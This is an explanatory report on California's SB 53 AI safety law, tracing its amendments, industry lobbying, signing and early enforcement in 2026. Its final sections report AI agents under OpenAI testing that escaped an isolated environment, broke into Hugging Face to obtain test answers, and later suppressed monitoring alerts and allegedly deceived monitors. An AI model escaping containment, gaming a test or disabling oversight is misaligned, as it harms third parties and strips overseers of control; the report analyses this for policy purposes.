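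In its July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked for contractors to be removed from SB 1047's whistleblower rules, but it got only part of what it wanted. The amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from that bill's whistleblower rules entirely, though no record shows that Anthropic repeated its request in 2025. Some journalists missed the change, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Safety Disclosure Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2025) still reported on 13 September that the bill protected contractors.

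### A narrower catastrophic risk

Nearly every duty in SB 53 depends on the term "catastrophic risk", so its definition affects what companies must test for, disclose and report. The September amendments kept the thresholds of 50 people killed or seriously injured and $1 billion of damage, but reduced the kinds of event that count.

The change to the cyberattack provision was probably the most important. The July version of the bill covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, according to the marked-up text in that month's analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The signed law covers a cyberattack only where the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang uses a model to write the code for an attack on a power grid but directs the attack, the event no longer fits this category, regardless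 of the death toll. The final version of SB 1047 covered both attacks carried out by a model on its own and attacks by people using a model's help.

A second change affected harm that builds up slowly. The July text counted damage from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and the final text counts only damage from a single incident. A model that ran a million small frauds, each costing its victim $2,000, would cause $2 billion in losses. These frauds would plainly have been one scheme under the July wording, but a company could argue under the signed law that they were a million separate incidents.

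The amendments also added exclusions:

- Information does not count if people can find it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model.
- Lawful activity of the federal government does not count.
- A fall in the value of shares is not damage to property.

The exclusion for public information covers a model that merely repeats a textbook, but probably not one that assembles scattered papers into a usable recipe for a weapon, because the recipe did not already exist in similar form. The exclusion for the federal government resembles Anthropic's 2024 request to leave US military and intelligence operations out of SB 1047, but that resemblance does not prove who asked for it in SB 53. The committee attributes all of these changes to opposition concerns in general.

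### Incidents that a company must report

The July text, as amended by the committee, listed five kinds of critical safety incident. The signed law lists four, three of which are defined more narrowly.

The bill previously required developers to report theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, whether or not it caused harm. The amended bill requires a report only if the theft or access "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to tell California under this provision until someone was hurt. By then the copy would have been in use for some time, and the developer might never learn that the injury was connected to the theft.

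Loss of control over a model previously counted as an incident if it caused death, injury or property damage. The amendments removed property damage, so a model that escaped its developer's control and destroyed a company's data would no longer count unless the losses were catastrophic. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls now counts only if it also demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This category still requires no actual harm, so it is the main exception to the committee's description of the change as a limit to incidents "that actually result in harm". The category for harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass kept its wording, but it covers less because the definition of catastrophic risk narrowed.

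The amendments removed the fifth category, a model's first crossing of a capability threshold that its developer had defined as dangerous. The committee's list of changes does not mention this removal separately. A report of such a crossing would have come before any harm. Under the signed law, the public may learn of the crossing from the transparency report when the company releases the model.

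Reports now go to Cal OES instead of the Attorney General. The deadline is still 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, in which case the company must tell a suitable authority such as the police. Cal OES, as an emergency agency, may well respond better to a disaster than the Attorney General would. But the Attorney General, who alone can sue for penalties, does not automatically see the reports, though Cal OES may share them with other state agencies.

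The estimated costs shifted from the Department of Justice toward Cal OES, along with the work. Under the earlier text, the Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year. Bennett's second analysis puts the cost to Cal OES in the low millions of dollars, while the Department of Justice's costs would depend mostly on whether it brought any cases.

The trade groups had complained since July about inflexible reporting deadlines and still wanted more time for investigations. They did not ask in their letter for narrower incident categories, and the records do not show who did.

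### What companies publish and what they may keep private

The July version of the bill required the protocol to describe a company's safety practices "in specific detail". The signed law requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each of ten subjects. It no longer specifically requires the company to say whether outsiders could reproduce its assessments, or whether it can shut its models down in an emergency. The trade groups thanked Wiener for lowering the level of detail, which shows that the industry wanted this change.

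The amendments also scaled back transparency reports, which must now include a summary of a developer's risk assessments and their results instead of the full results. The July version would also have required a developer to publish its reasons for releasing a model that posed a catastrophic risk. That requirement, which the final law omits, was the closest thing in SB 53 to SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases.

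The biggest loss of public information concerns models that companies use internally, whether or not they later release them. The committee's staff considered these especially important because the most serious risks may appear well before release. The July text required large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Under the 5 September text, they instead send Cal OES a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, and the summary is exempt from the state's public records law.

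Companies had a reasonable case for confidentiality. An assessment of an unreleased model might reveal trade secrets or show an attacker where its safeguards are weak, and the trade groups had raised both concerns. But the act only requires Cal OES to receive the summaries on internal use and restrict access to them, and does not require anyone to read them. By contrast, the agency must review developers' incident reports and describe them in anonymised form in a yearly report to the Legislature and the governor.

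The amendments also softened the rule against false statements. Under the July text, a developer could not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it managed that risk. The final text exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A company that relies on careful tests to report that a model cannot help build a weapon does not break the rule if the tests later prove wrong. But the exemption probably would not cover an executive who sincerely announces that all tests are complete without having asked anyone, because the statement was made in good faith but was not reasonable.

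The exception protects honest scientific error, which seems right in a field where the tests are so immature. It will also make cases harder to win, because a company accused of falsehood can point to what its staff believed at the time. In their letter, the trade groups worry about "punishing good-faith developers", but they are discussing penalties and do not claim credit for the exception. The same exception applies to the law's ban on large developers misleading the public about whether they follow their own protocols.

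### Local rules, federal standards and computing clusters

The September text blocks any California city or county rule adopted since 1 January 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where several of the companies are based, cannot impose its own audits or testing rules for that risk. General local laws still apply to AI companies. The committee lists the provision among the answers to opponents but does not say who asked for it. Companies had complained mainly about a patchwork of state laws, according to Transformer, but a California statute cannot override the laws of other states.

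OpenAI had proposed a different remedy on 11 August, when its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law contains a much narrower version of this idea. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are at least as strict as California's, and developers may then follow the federal rules instead. European commitments do not qualify. The text limits this option to incident reporting, although the committee's analysis describes it as if it could replace compliance with the whole bill. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then fails to meet it violates California law.

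SB 53 has none of SB 1047's customer checks for computing clusters. They were already absent from the July text, before Wiener's September amendments. The opening summary of Bennett's first floor analysis states that the bill required these checks, but neither his own list of the bill's main provisions nor the signed law includes them. The sentence is most likely left over from an analysis of SB 1047.

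### What remained binding

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its safety protocol. The words "comply with" were not in the corresponding sentence of the July text, so on this point the September version is a little firmer. The ten subjects that the protocol has to address are:

1. how it takes account of national and international standards and industry best practice;
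2. the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. measures to reduce those risks;
4. how the company reviews its assessments before it releases a model or uses it widely inside the company;
5. the use of third parties;
6. when and how the company updates the protocol;
7. security for unreleased model weights;
8. the response to critical safety incidents;
9. internal governance;
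10. risks from internal use, including a model that gets around its overseers.

The law sets no minimum for any of these. A company decides for itself which capabilities are dangerous and what it will do about them, and is then legally required to do it. This gives a careful company an incentive to promise less, since only a specific promise is easy to break. A company that promises to "conduct appropriate testing" faces far less legal risk than one that names its tests.

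A developer can also change its protocol, which it must review once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the text does not require publication before the change takes effect. A company could apparently drop a test, release the model the next day and publish its justification three weeks later. It could not lawfully claim in the meantime that it had run the test.

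The amendments kept several other duties. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments before or at release. They may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must generally explain what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. They must also give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to directors every quarter. If a covered employee shows that protected reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

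The table compares the signed law with three earlier texts. The July 2025 column includes the amendments the privacy committee agreed to that month.

| Subject | SB 1047 as introduced | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10^26 operations, or equal performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations; revenue above $100 million | Full duties above $500 million revenue |
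| Safety protocol | Filed with regulator | Published, with prescribed contents | Published in specific detail | Published; company describes its approach |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned | Banned | Allowed, with published reasons | Allowed |
| Third-party audits | No fixed schedule | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| State oversight | Frontier Model Division | Board of Frontier Models; Attorney General | Attorney General | Cal OES; Attorney General |
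| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | 15 days; theft of weights included | 15 days; theft only after injury |
| Contractors as whistleblowers | Not compared | Protected | Protected | Unprotected |
| Computing clusters | Customer checks | Customer checks | No duties | No duties |
| Highest fine on a developer | 30 percent of development cost | 30 percent of computing cost | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
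| Harm needed for a fine | No | Yes, or imminent risk | No | No |

### Penalties for different conduct

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047 as passed, a company that spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model could have faced a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation and up to $300 million for a later one. The committee's staff called SB 53's penalty "much more lenient". It is also far below the $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones in the bill that New York's legislature had passed in June.

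SB 1047 as passed allowed the state to fine a developer only if there was harm or an imminent risk. SB 53 allows it to fine a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own protocol, even if no one is harmed.

If a company skips the tests it promised and nobody is hurt, SB 1047 as passed would have imposed no fine, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million. If a company instead follows a weak protocol fully, reports everything honestly and releases a model that contributes to a disaster, the state could have argued under SB 1047 that the release posed an unreasonable risk and sought $100 million. SB 53 provides no penalty, and victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

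The September change to penalties was also less one-sided than the committee's summary suggests. In the July version, penalties ranged from $10,000 for a minor violation, to $100,000 for a knowing violation that endangered nobody, to $10 million for the worst repeated violations. The signed law caps all penalties at $1 million, requires courts to set the amount according to the severity of the violation, and drops the 30-day grace period for minor violations. The maximum therefore fell by 90% for the worst repeated violations and rose tenfold for a company that knowingly skips its tests without endangering anyone. Some press reports still give the old $10 million maximum.

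The trade groups complained that under this change a company could face a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations and for enforcement only against material failures, but Wiener did not grant either request. A court would be unlikely to impose the maximum for a late document, because it must consider severity, but the old penalty scale did not allow a fine that large for a late document at all.

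Even the full $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any developer that can be fined, and much less for Google or Meta. The publicity from a lawsuit by the Attorney General might do more damage than the fine. The total could exceed $1 million, since the limit applies to each violation, but the law does not specify how to count violations. If a company skips ten tests that its protocol requires, a court would have to decide whether that is one violation or ten.

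## Anthropic's endorsement and the signing of SB 53 (September 2025)

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after Wiener's last amendments. It was the first large AI company to back the bill, according to KQED. Anthropic asked California to pass SB 53, whereas in August 2024 Amodei had told Newsom only that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom signed SB 53 three weeks after the endorsement, but there are likelier explanations than Anthropic's support.

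### Anthropic's reasons and remaining wishes

Anthropic's main argument was about competition. Anthropic (2025) wrote that it and other frontier companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already had safety protocols but had adopted them voluntarily. As models became more powerful, a company might cut back its safety and disclosure work to keep up with rivals. If the law required all of them to disclose, no company could gain an advantage by dropping disclosure.

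This argument is stronger for disclosure than for safety. SB 53 stops a large developer from abandoning its protocol, but a company under pressure can still rewrite it with weaker commitments. Anthropic also claimed the bill would legally hold all covered models to "this standard", but each developer writes its own.

Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. By its own account, the bill would "formalize practices" the company already followed, so compliance would cost it little and might cost more for competitors that were less careful. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic had managed such testing "while being a profitable and fast-growing company", and that other large companies could too.

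Anthropic also liked that the bill relied on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" it saw in SB 1047. It wrote that SB 53 put the Working Group's motto, "trust but verify", into practice. That description was generous, because the bill had lost its audits, its main means of verification, six days earlier. Anthropic still preferred federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations", but it did not expect AI progress to pause until Washington agreed on them.

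The announcement ended with three ways the law should go further. Anthropic called the threshold of 10^26 operations "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. It wanted developers to be required to give more detail about their tests and safeguards. And it thought regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology changed.

The September amendments had just weakened the bill on the last two points by requiring less detail in protocols and removing the Attorney General's power to redefine who was covered. Anthropic's position had also changed. In July 2024 it had asked legislators to let a state agency raise SB 1047's threshold, but had not proposed letting the agency lower it. Its wish for more detail is easier to reconcile with its earlier complaints about exact and repeatable tests, since a company can describe its tests fully without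 the state choosing them. Anthropic did not ask for the audits to be restored, or for the protection of contractors who report dangers.

If Anthropic meant what it published, it would probably have endorsed a somewhat stricter bill, and Wiener did not need to give up those two provisions to win its support. But a company risks little by asking for stricter rules once legislators have settled the text, which is one reason to doubt that Anthropic meant it. In its letter to legislators, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed it, Anthropic also left out all three wishes and conceded only that no major piece of legislation is perfect.

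### Amodei on the two bills

Amodei told KQED that SB 1047 had "a good idea at the heart of it", but he feared its precise tests would soon be out of date. He praised SB 53 for focusing on catastrophic risks, "things like large-scale cyberattacks", and for treating large and small companies differently. He said Anthropic did not want to hold back competitors, or even to be "accused of stifling competition".

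These two points distinguish the bills less than Amodei implied. SB 1047 also dealt with catastrophes, and its $100 million cost threshold already spared most start-ups, although SB 53's revenue threshold exempts more companies. His example was also a little out of date, because the September amendments had limited the cyberattacks covered to those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The larger differences were that SB 53 did not require audits, ban dangerous releases or penalize harm itself. KQED does not quote Amodei on any of these, though he did say that SB 53 could go further.

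Wiener responded with a written statement saying that AI companies' positions on safety could be hard to predict and praising Anthropic as an exception. But Anthropic's position on SB 1047 had been hard to predict until late August 2024.

### Support, silence and "oppose unless amended"

Groups that write to a California committee can register formal support for a bill, asking legislators to pass it, or opposition, asking them to reject it. A neutral group would ask for neither. A group that registers as "oppose unless amended" counts as opposed, but it tells the bill's author which changes would end its opposition. A company that registers no position may be neutral, or it may be trying to influence the bill privately or through a trade association.

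The table shows the positions listed in the committee's analysis for the 11 September hearing, and what the companies and groups said or did elsewhere.

| Company or group | Formal position | Other statements and actions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Support | Called the signed law "a strong framework" |
| OpenAI | None | Asked Newsom in August to accept federal or European commitments instead of state rules |
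| Meta | None | Launched a political fund in California; called the law "a positive step" after the signing |
| Google | None | Already had a safety protocol |
| Andreessen Horowitz | None | Suggested that some California bills might be unconstitutional; backed a political fund |
| California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Computer & Communications Industry Association | Oppose unless amended | Thanked Wiener for his amendments and asked for more |
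| Insights Association | Oppose unless amended | |
| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | Oppose | Promised after the signing to keep working against "undue burdens" |
| Chamber of Progress, Consumer Technology Association | Oppose | Lobbied against the bill |
| Business Software Association, Los Angeles County Business Federation | Oppose | |

OpenAI was silent in the committee's records, but it wrote to Newsom about state AI safety law. Lehane (2025) opened the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, by thanking Newsom for supporting the technology sector and pointing out that AI was adding billions of dollars to the state budget. In a post about the letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) asked readers to imagine the Space Race if state-by-state rules had held back the transistor.

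The letter, quoted by PYMNTS, also described the European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI had just said it would sign, as having "requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". If so, SB 53 would have created little extra work for OpenAI. It would have required more public disclosure, however, since the European code requires companies to write safety protocols but not to publish them in full, as Transformer points out. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher quoted by Transformer, suspected that OpenAI's real aim was to "make the number of bills go down".

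Lehane was still arguing for nationwide rules that autumn, but later in the year OpenAI lobbied New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to align her state's RAISE Act with SB 53, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The company evidently found SB 53 tolerable, at least compared with a stricter bill.

Meta's approval also came late, after Newsom had signed the bill. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quotes a Meta spokesperson calling the law "a positive step" towards balanced regulation, and presents this as a sign that other developers "got behind Wiener's effort" this time. But Meta had not registered support while legislators were considering the bill, and in August it had launched a super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections, to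 discourage AI regulation in California.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman backed another super PAC, Leading the Future, with the same aim. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* reports that the firm also suggested in a blog post that some California bills might violate the constitutional rule against states unfairly restricting interstate trade. Opponents were less public than in 2024, and Transformer reports that they mostly took their complaints to Wiener's office.

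The three trade groups that opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it were still bargaining in the last week. They wanted the bill to state that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. They also called the quarterly reports on internal use unnecessary. The Legislature did not change the text after 5 September, so the groups did not get what they asked for. On the day of the signing, KQED still counted the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet among the opponents.

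### The votes

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's amendments by 29 to 8 the next day. The Senate had voted 37 to 0 for the bill in May, before Wiener added safety protocols, incident reports and penalties, and the September cuts did not win back unanimous support.

The eight votes against SB 53 may have had little to do with AI. The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) gives the same result, 29 to 8, for several other bills in that sitting, including bills on public transport funding, public financing of election campaigns, and changes of name and gender.

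SB 53 received 59 votes in the Assembly, 18 more than it needed to pass, and 29 in the Senate, eight more than it needed. SB 1047 had passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 had the two-thirds majority in both houses needed to override a veto.

### The signing

Newsom received the bill on 23 September and signed it on the 29th, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The New York Times called the law "one of the strongest sets of regulations in the nation" in a report reprinted by the Hawaii Tribune-Herald as *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025). In its headline, KQED called it a bill tailored to the industry's tastes. Both descriptions are defensible, because hardly any other state had comparable rules.

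In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) told senators that the Working Group's report had provided "a roadmap" and that SB 53 built on it. He did not return to his 2024 objection to regulating models by size. Two of the message's six paragraphs deal with federal law. He wrote that if Congress or the federal government adopted standards at least as protective as California's, the state should align its rules with them so that businesses did not face duplicate or conflicting duties. He pointed to the bill's provision on federal incident reporting as a start.

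That was close to what OpenAI had asked for in August, though the bill did not go nearly as far. Anthropic and others also preferred federal rules, so the resemblance does not show whom Newsom had listened to. He mentioned no company in his message.

Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), a longer statement released the same day, mentions Google, Apple and Nvidia as evidence of the state's economic strength but does not mention Anthropic. Newsom says the law "strikes that balance" between protecting communities and letting the industry thrive. The Working Group's three leaders praise it cautiously, saying it "moves us towards" the principles in their report. Wiener thanks Newsom for convening the group and for "working with us to refine the legislation".

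### How much did the endorsement matter?

One reason to think Anthropic's endorsement mattered is that it came three days before the last committee hearing and three weeks before Newsom signed the bill. KQED called it "a big win" for Wiener and thought it might help convince Newsom, and Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53* called it "rare and major". But journalists made these judgments on the day of the announcement, before anyone could have seen an effect.

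Legislators at least heard about the endorsement. The committee's staff named Anthropic in the opening summary of their analysis and printed its letter as the only argument in support, although the bill had more than fifty registered supporters. A legislator worried about harm to the industry could see from the analysis that a company the bill would regulate considered it workable. After the signing, Jack Clark wrote that Anthropic was proud to have helped "bring industry to the table". Clark is an interested party, and no other frontier developer was on the list of supporters.

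Anthropic's endorsement had little visible effect on the votes. According to LegiScan, Assembly committees had approved the bill by 12–0, 10–0 and 11–1 before the endorsement, and the privacy committee approved it by 12–1 afterwards. The endorsement may have won a few of the extra votes on the Assembly floor, but the bill would have passed without them.

The endorsement could therefore have mattered mainly to Newsom, and he already had strong reasons to sign. He had commissioned the report that Wiener based the bill on, and vetoing it would have looked like rejecting his own experts. Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025), a press release from the network of one of the bill's sponsors, also credits the Working Group.

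Newsom's office had also helped to shape the text. Wiener indicated this in his thanks in the governor's press release and at the September hearing, and Encode, another sponsor, gave a similar account. A governor may still veto a bill that his staff have negotiated, but he has much less reason to. If the negotiations ended with the amendments of 5 September, Anthropic announced its support after Newsom's office had obtained the changes it wanted.

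Opposition was also much weaker than in 2024. The San Francisco Public Press counts 165 opponents on the industry side of SB 1047, while the committee listed nine groups against SB 53. Committee staff warned that some of the listed positions might be out of date. The large developers' silence may have helped Newsom more than Anthropic's support did, since he could sign without a public fight with Google, Meta or OpenAI. Still, GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that large companies spent millions on a last-ditch campaign against the bill, and that the signing did not surprise people who had followed it.

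Before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI and a prominent critic of SB 1047, told Transformer he was about 75 percent confident that the bill would become law by the end of September. For comparison, Newsom had vetoed about 18 percent of the bills that legislators passed in the final days of the 2024 session, according to CalMatters (2025). If Ball was right, the endorsement and everything else that happened in September could have raised the chance of a signature by at most 25 percentage points. But his figure was one person's guess, and he may already have expected Anthropic to support the bill.

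Anthropic probably had more influence over the bill's contents than over Newsom's decision. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the company had provided "technical assistance" before it endorsed the bill, and Anthropic had hired a lobbying firm in Sacramento. Wiener had also written to several AI companies in July to ask for suggestions, and he held discussions with TechNet. KQED's report on the endorsement links to a Politico article whose web address refers to "apparent input from OpenAI, others" in the amendments. Sunny Gandhi of Encode said AI companies, which he did not name, had pressed Wiener's team about the risks of protecting too many whistleblowers.

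The endorsement most likely helped a bill that Newsom was already inclined to sign. It let him answer claims that no serious developer could accept the law. His failure to mention Anthropic is only weak evidence that the endorsement didn't help, because a governor who signs a safety law has good reason not to thank a company that the law regulates.

The records that could show how much Anthropic influenced the outcome are not public. When the San Francisco Public Press asked for documents on who had influenced the bill, the Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but withheld direct communications with Wiener and his staff, under an exemption that permitted withholding them but did not require it. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to name the people and organisations involved. There is also no public record of what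 Anthropic told the governor's office in private, or of whether Newsom had decided to sign before 8 September. If Anthropic promised its support in return for particular amendments, its influence was greater than the public endorsement suggests. If Newsom's staff had already approved the final text without such a promise, the endorsement probably changed very little.

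## SB 53 in force: what the dropped provisions would have changed (2026)

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its hardest case so far came in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The break-in is a poor match for the law's definition of what a developer must report, and a better match for the definitions Wiener gave up. When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November, he brought both claims under older, more general laws.

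### The first protocols

Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework, its protocol under the new law, in December 2025. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that sabotage their developer's work or escape its control. Anthropic wrote that much of the framework reflected practices it had followed for years, which is consistent with what it said when it endorsed the bill.

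Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, in which it could promise more than the law required. The Attorney General can seek a fine if the company breaks the framework SB 53 requires, but has a case under SB 53 for a breach of the voluntary policy only if the company also misled the public about catastrophic risk. Nothing suggests that Anthropic kept the two separate in bad faith, but a company with two documents can put its more ambitious commitments in the one the state cannot enforce.

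OpenAI and Google DeepMind also already had protocols, so SB 53 changed the consequences of breaking a protocol more than what outsiders could read about the largest companies. Its most novel duties require summaries of risks from internal use and incident reports to Cal OES, neither of which the public sees.

Someone in the Attorney General's office also has to understand these documents well enough to spot a breach. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's recent AI laws.

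### The claim about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project made the first public allegation of a breach. The non-profit, which monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, without safeguards the company had promised in its own protocol. OpenAI had treated the model as reaching the protocol's "High" level of cybersecurity risk. According to the Midas Project, the protocol called for protection at that level against misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, such as a model hiding its actions from the people supervising it).

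OpenAI disputed the claim, Fortune reported. It said the protocol required those safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had the latter ability. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law.

Whether OpenAI broke the law thus depends on the meaning of a passage that OpenAI wrote and can rewrite. The July 2025 text of SB 53 would have required auditors to point out passages too vague to check, but only from 2030. Under SB 1047, audits would have begun in 2026. SB 53 has stronger penalties for a case like this one, though, because it allows a fine even if nobody is harmed.

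Bonta's announcements about OpenAI between September and November 2026 do not mention the allegation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes the company's first account, which names GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable prerelease model". OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse dangerous cyber tasks in order to see everything they could do.

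The models ran as agents, software that uses a model and other tools to perform tasks with little human direction. They should have stayed in a test environment cut off from the internet, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face, which concluded that they were trying to get the answers to the test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the state's figures of about 700 agents and roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI said the incident had not affected its own customers' data or its products.

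On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. By its own account, it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. Several states' attorneys general complained in a joint letter on 4 August that OpenAI had never confirmed that its isolated environment was actually isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to describing the attack as a "loss of human control". She argued that the phrase confuses a model's autonomy with a badly designed reward on a task that OpenAI had assigned the model and given it the access to perform. Bonta likewise rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The description matters legally because loss of control is one of the categories in SB 53, and because a company has a weaker excuse for harm it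 could have foreseen.

### Four categories of critical safety incident

SB 53 covered the stronger model even though it was still unreleased. The California Assembly analysis of July 2025 defined catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and the signed law kept those words. The duty to report critical safety incidents also applies whether or not a model has been released. Only the transparency report depends on release, as Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers Of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains, so OpenAI did not have to publish one for a model it was still testing internally.

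OpenAI had to report the break-in if both models exceeded 10^26 operations, as its leading models presumably do, and the break-in fell into any of the law's four categories.

The category for model weights covers unauthorised access or theft only if it leads to death or injury. Bonta alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, which would be alarming if those systems held weights. But nobody has reported that the agents copied or changed any weights, and nobody was hurt.

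The incident comes closer to counting as harm from a catastrophic risk than it first appears. The definition covers cyberattacks that a model conducts without meaningful human oversight, and this was one, so Wiener's decision to leave out attacks that people direct with a model's help made no difference here. But the definition, which the law firm O'Melveny calls "narrow", also sets thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, and access to five datasets comes nowhere near them. A court would more naturally require the catastrophe itself, though one could argue that a catastrophic risk has "materialised" once an attack of the dangerous kind takes place, however little damage it does.

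Most people would call the break-in a loss of control, and OpenAI has acknowledged to the state that it lost control of its agents. But the signed law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so it excludes the break-in whether or not Khlaaf's objection is right.

That leaves deception, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, and probably not to see whether the models would deceive OpenAI, so the exception for tests should not apply. The increase in risk is also plausible. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

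The doubtful element is deception. The attorneys general wrote that the agents escaped by exploiting a software vulnerability, which does not in itself require deceiving anyone. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Bonta's more general claim that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". OpenAI probably had to report the incident if the agents at Hugging Face did this during their escape, but probably not if they simply broke out while nobody was watching.

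A later discovery fits this category better than the break-in does. The Associated Press notes that in early October OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Such conduct subverts monitoring outside any test, though a lawyer could still argue over whether disabling monitoring is a deceptive technique.

OpenAI would have had 15 days to report, or until about 5 August if the period began with its public disclosure. Neither Bonta's announcements nor the press accounts of his suit mention a report to Cal OES. Such a report would be exempt from the public records law, and the agency's yearly summaries, which start in 2027, will be anonymised. So outsiders may never learn whether OpenAI filed one, or which category it relied on. They learned of the attack because Hugging Face announced it and OpenAI then chose to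 explain its part.

### The same event under the earlier texts

Under the July 2025 wording of SB 53, OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in. That version covered loss of control that caused any damage to property, however small. Hugging Face had to investigate and repair the servers that the intruders compromised, which probably counted as damage even if reading five datasets did not. The deception category was also broader than in the final law, because it did not require an increase in catastrophic risk.

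The July text would also have sent the report to Attorney General Bonta instead of Cal OES, and he would have received OpenAI's formal account in early August. He announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. He could already read the press coverage in July, so the earlier text would mainly have given him a document that OpenAI was legally answerable for.

The dropped duty to report when a model first crossed a dangerous capability threshold might have mattered even earlier. The obvious candidate for such a report is GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as "High" for cyber risk in February. But OpenAI did so as a precaution and could have denied that the model had crossed any threshold. If OpenAI had filed a report, the state would have learned that it was working with models of this kind five months before one of them took part in an attack, but not that the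 test environment was insecure.

SB 1047 as passed based its test on risk instead of injury. An event counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of several ways, including a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of a developer's technical or administrative controls. The break-in involved both. OpenAI could have argued that an intrusion with so little damage did not increase the risk of a disaster costing $500 million, but that would have been hard to maintain after the company had called the event a warning shot for the world.

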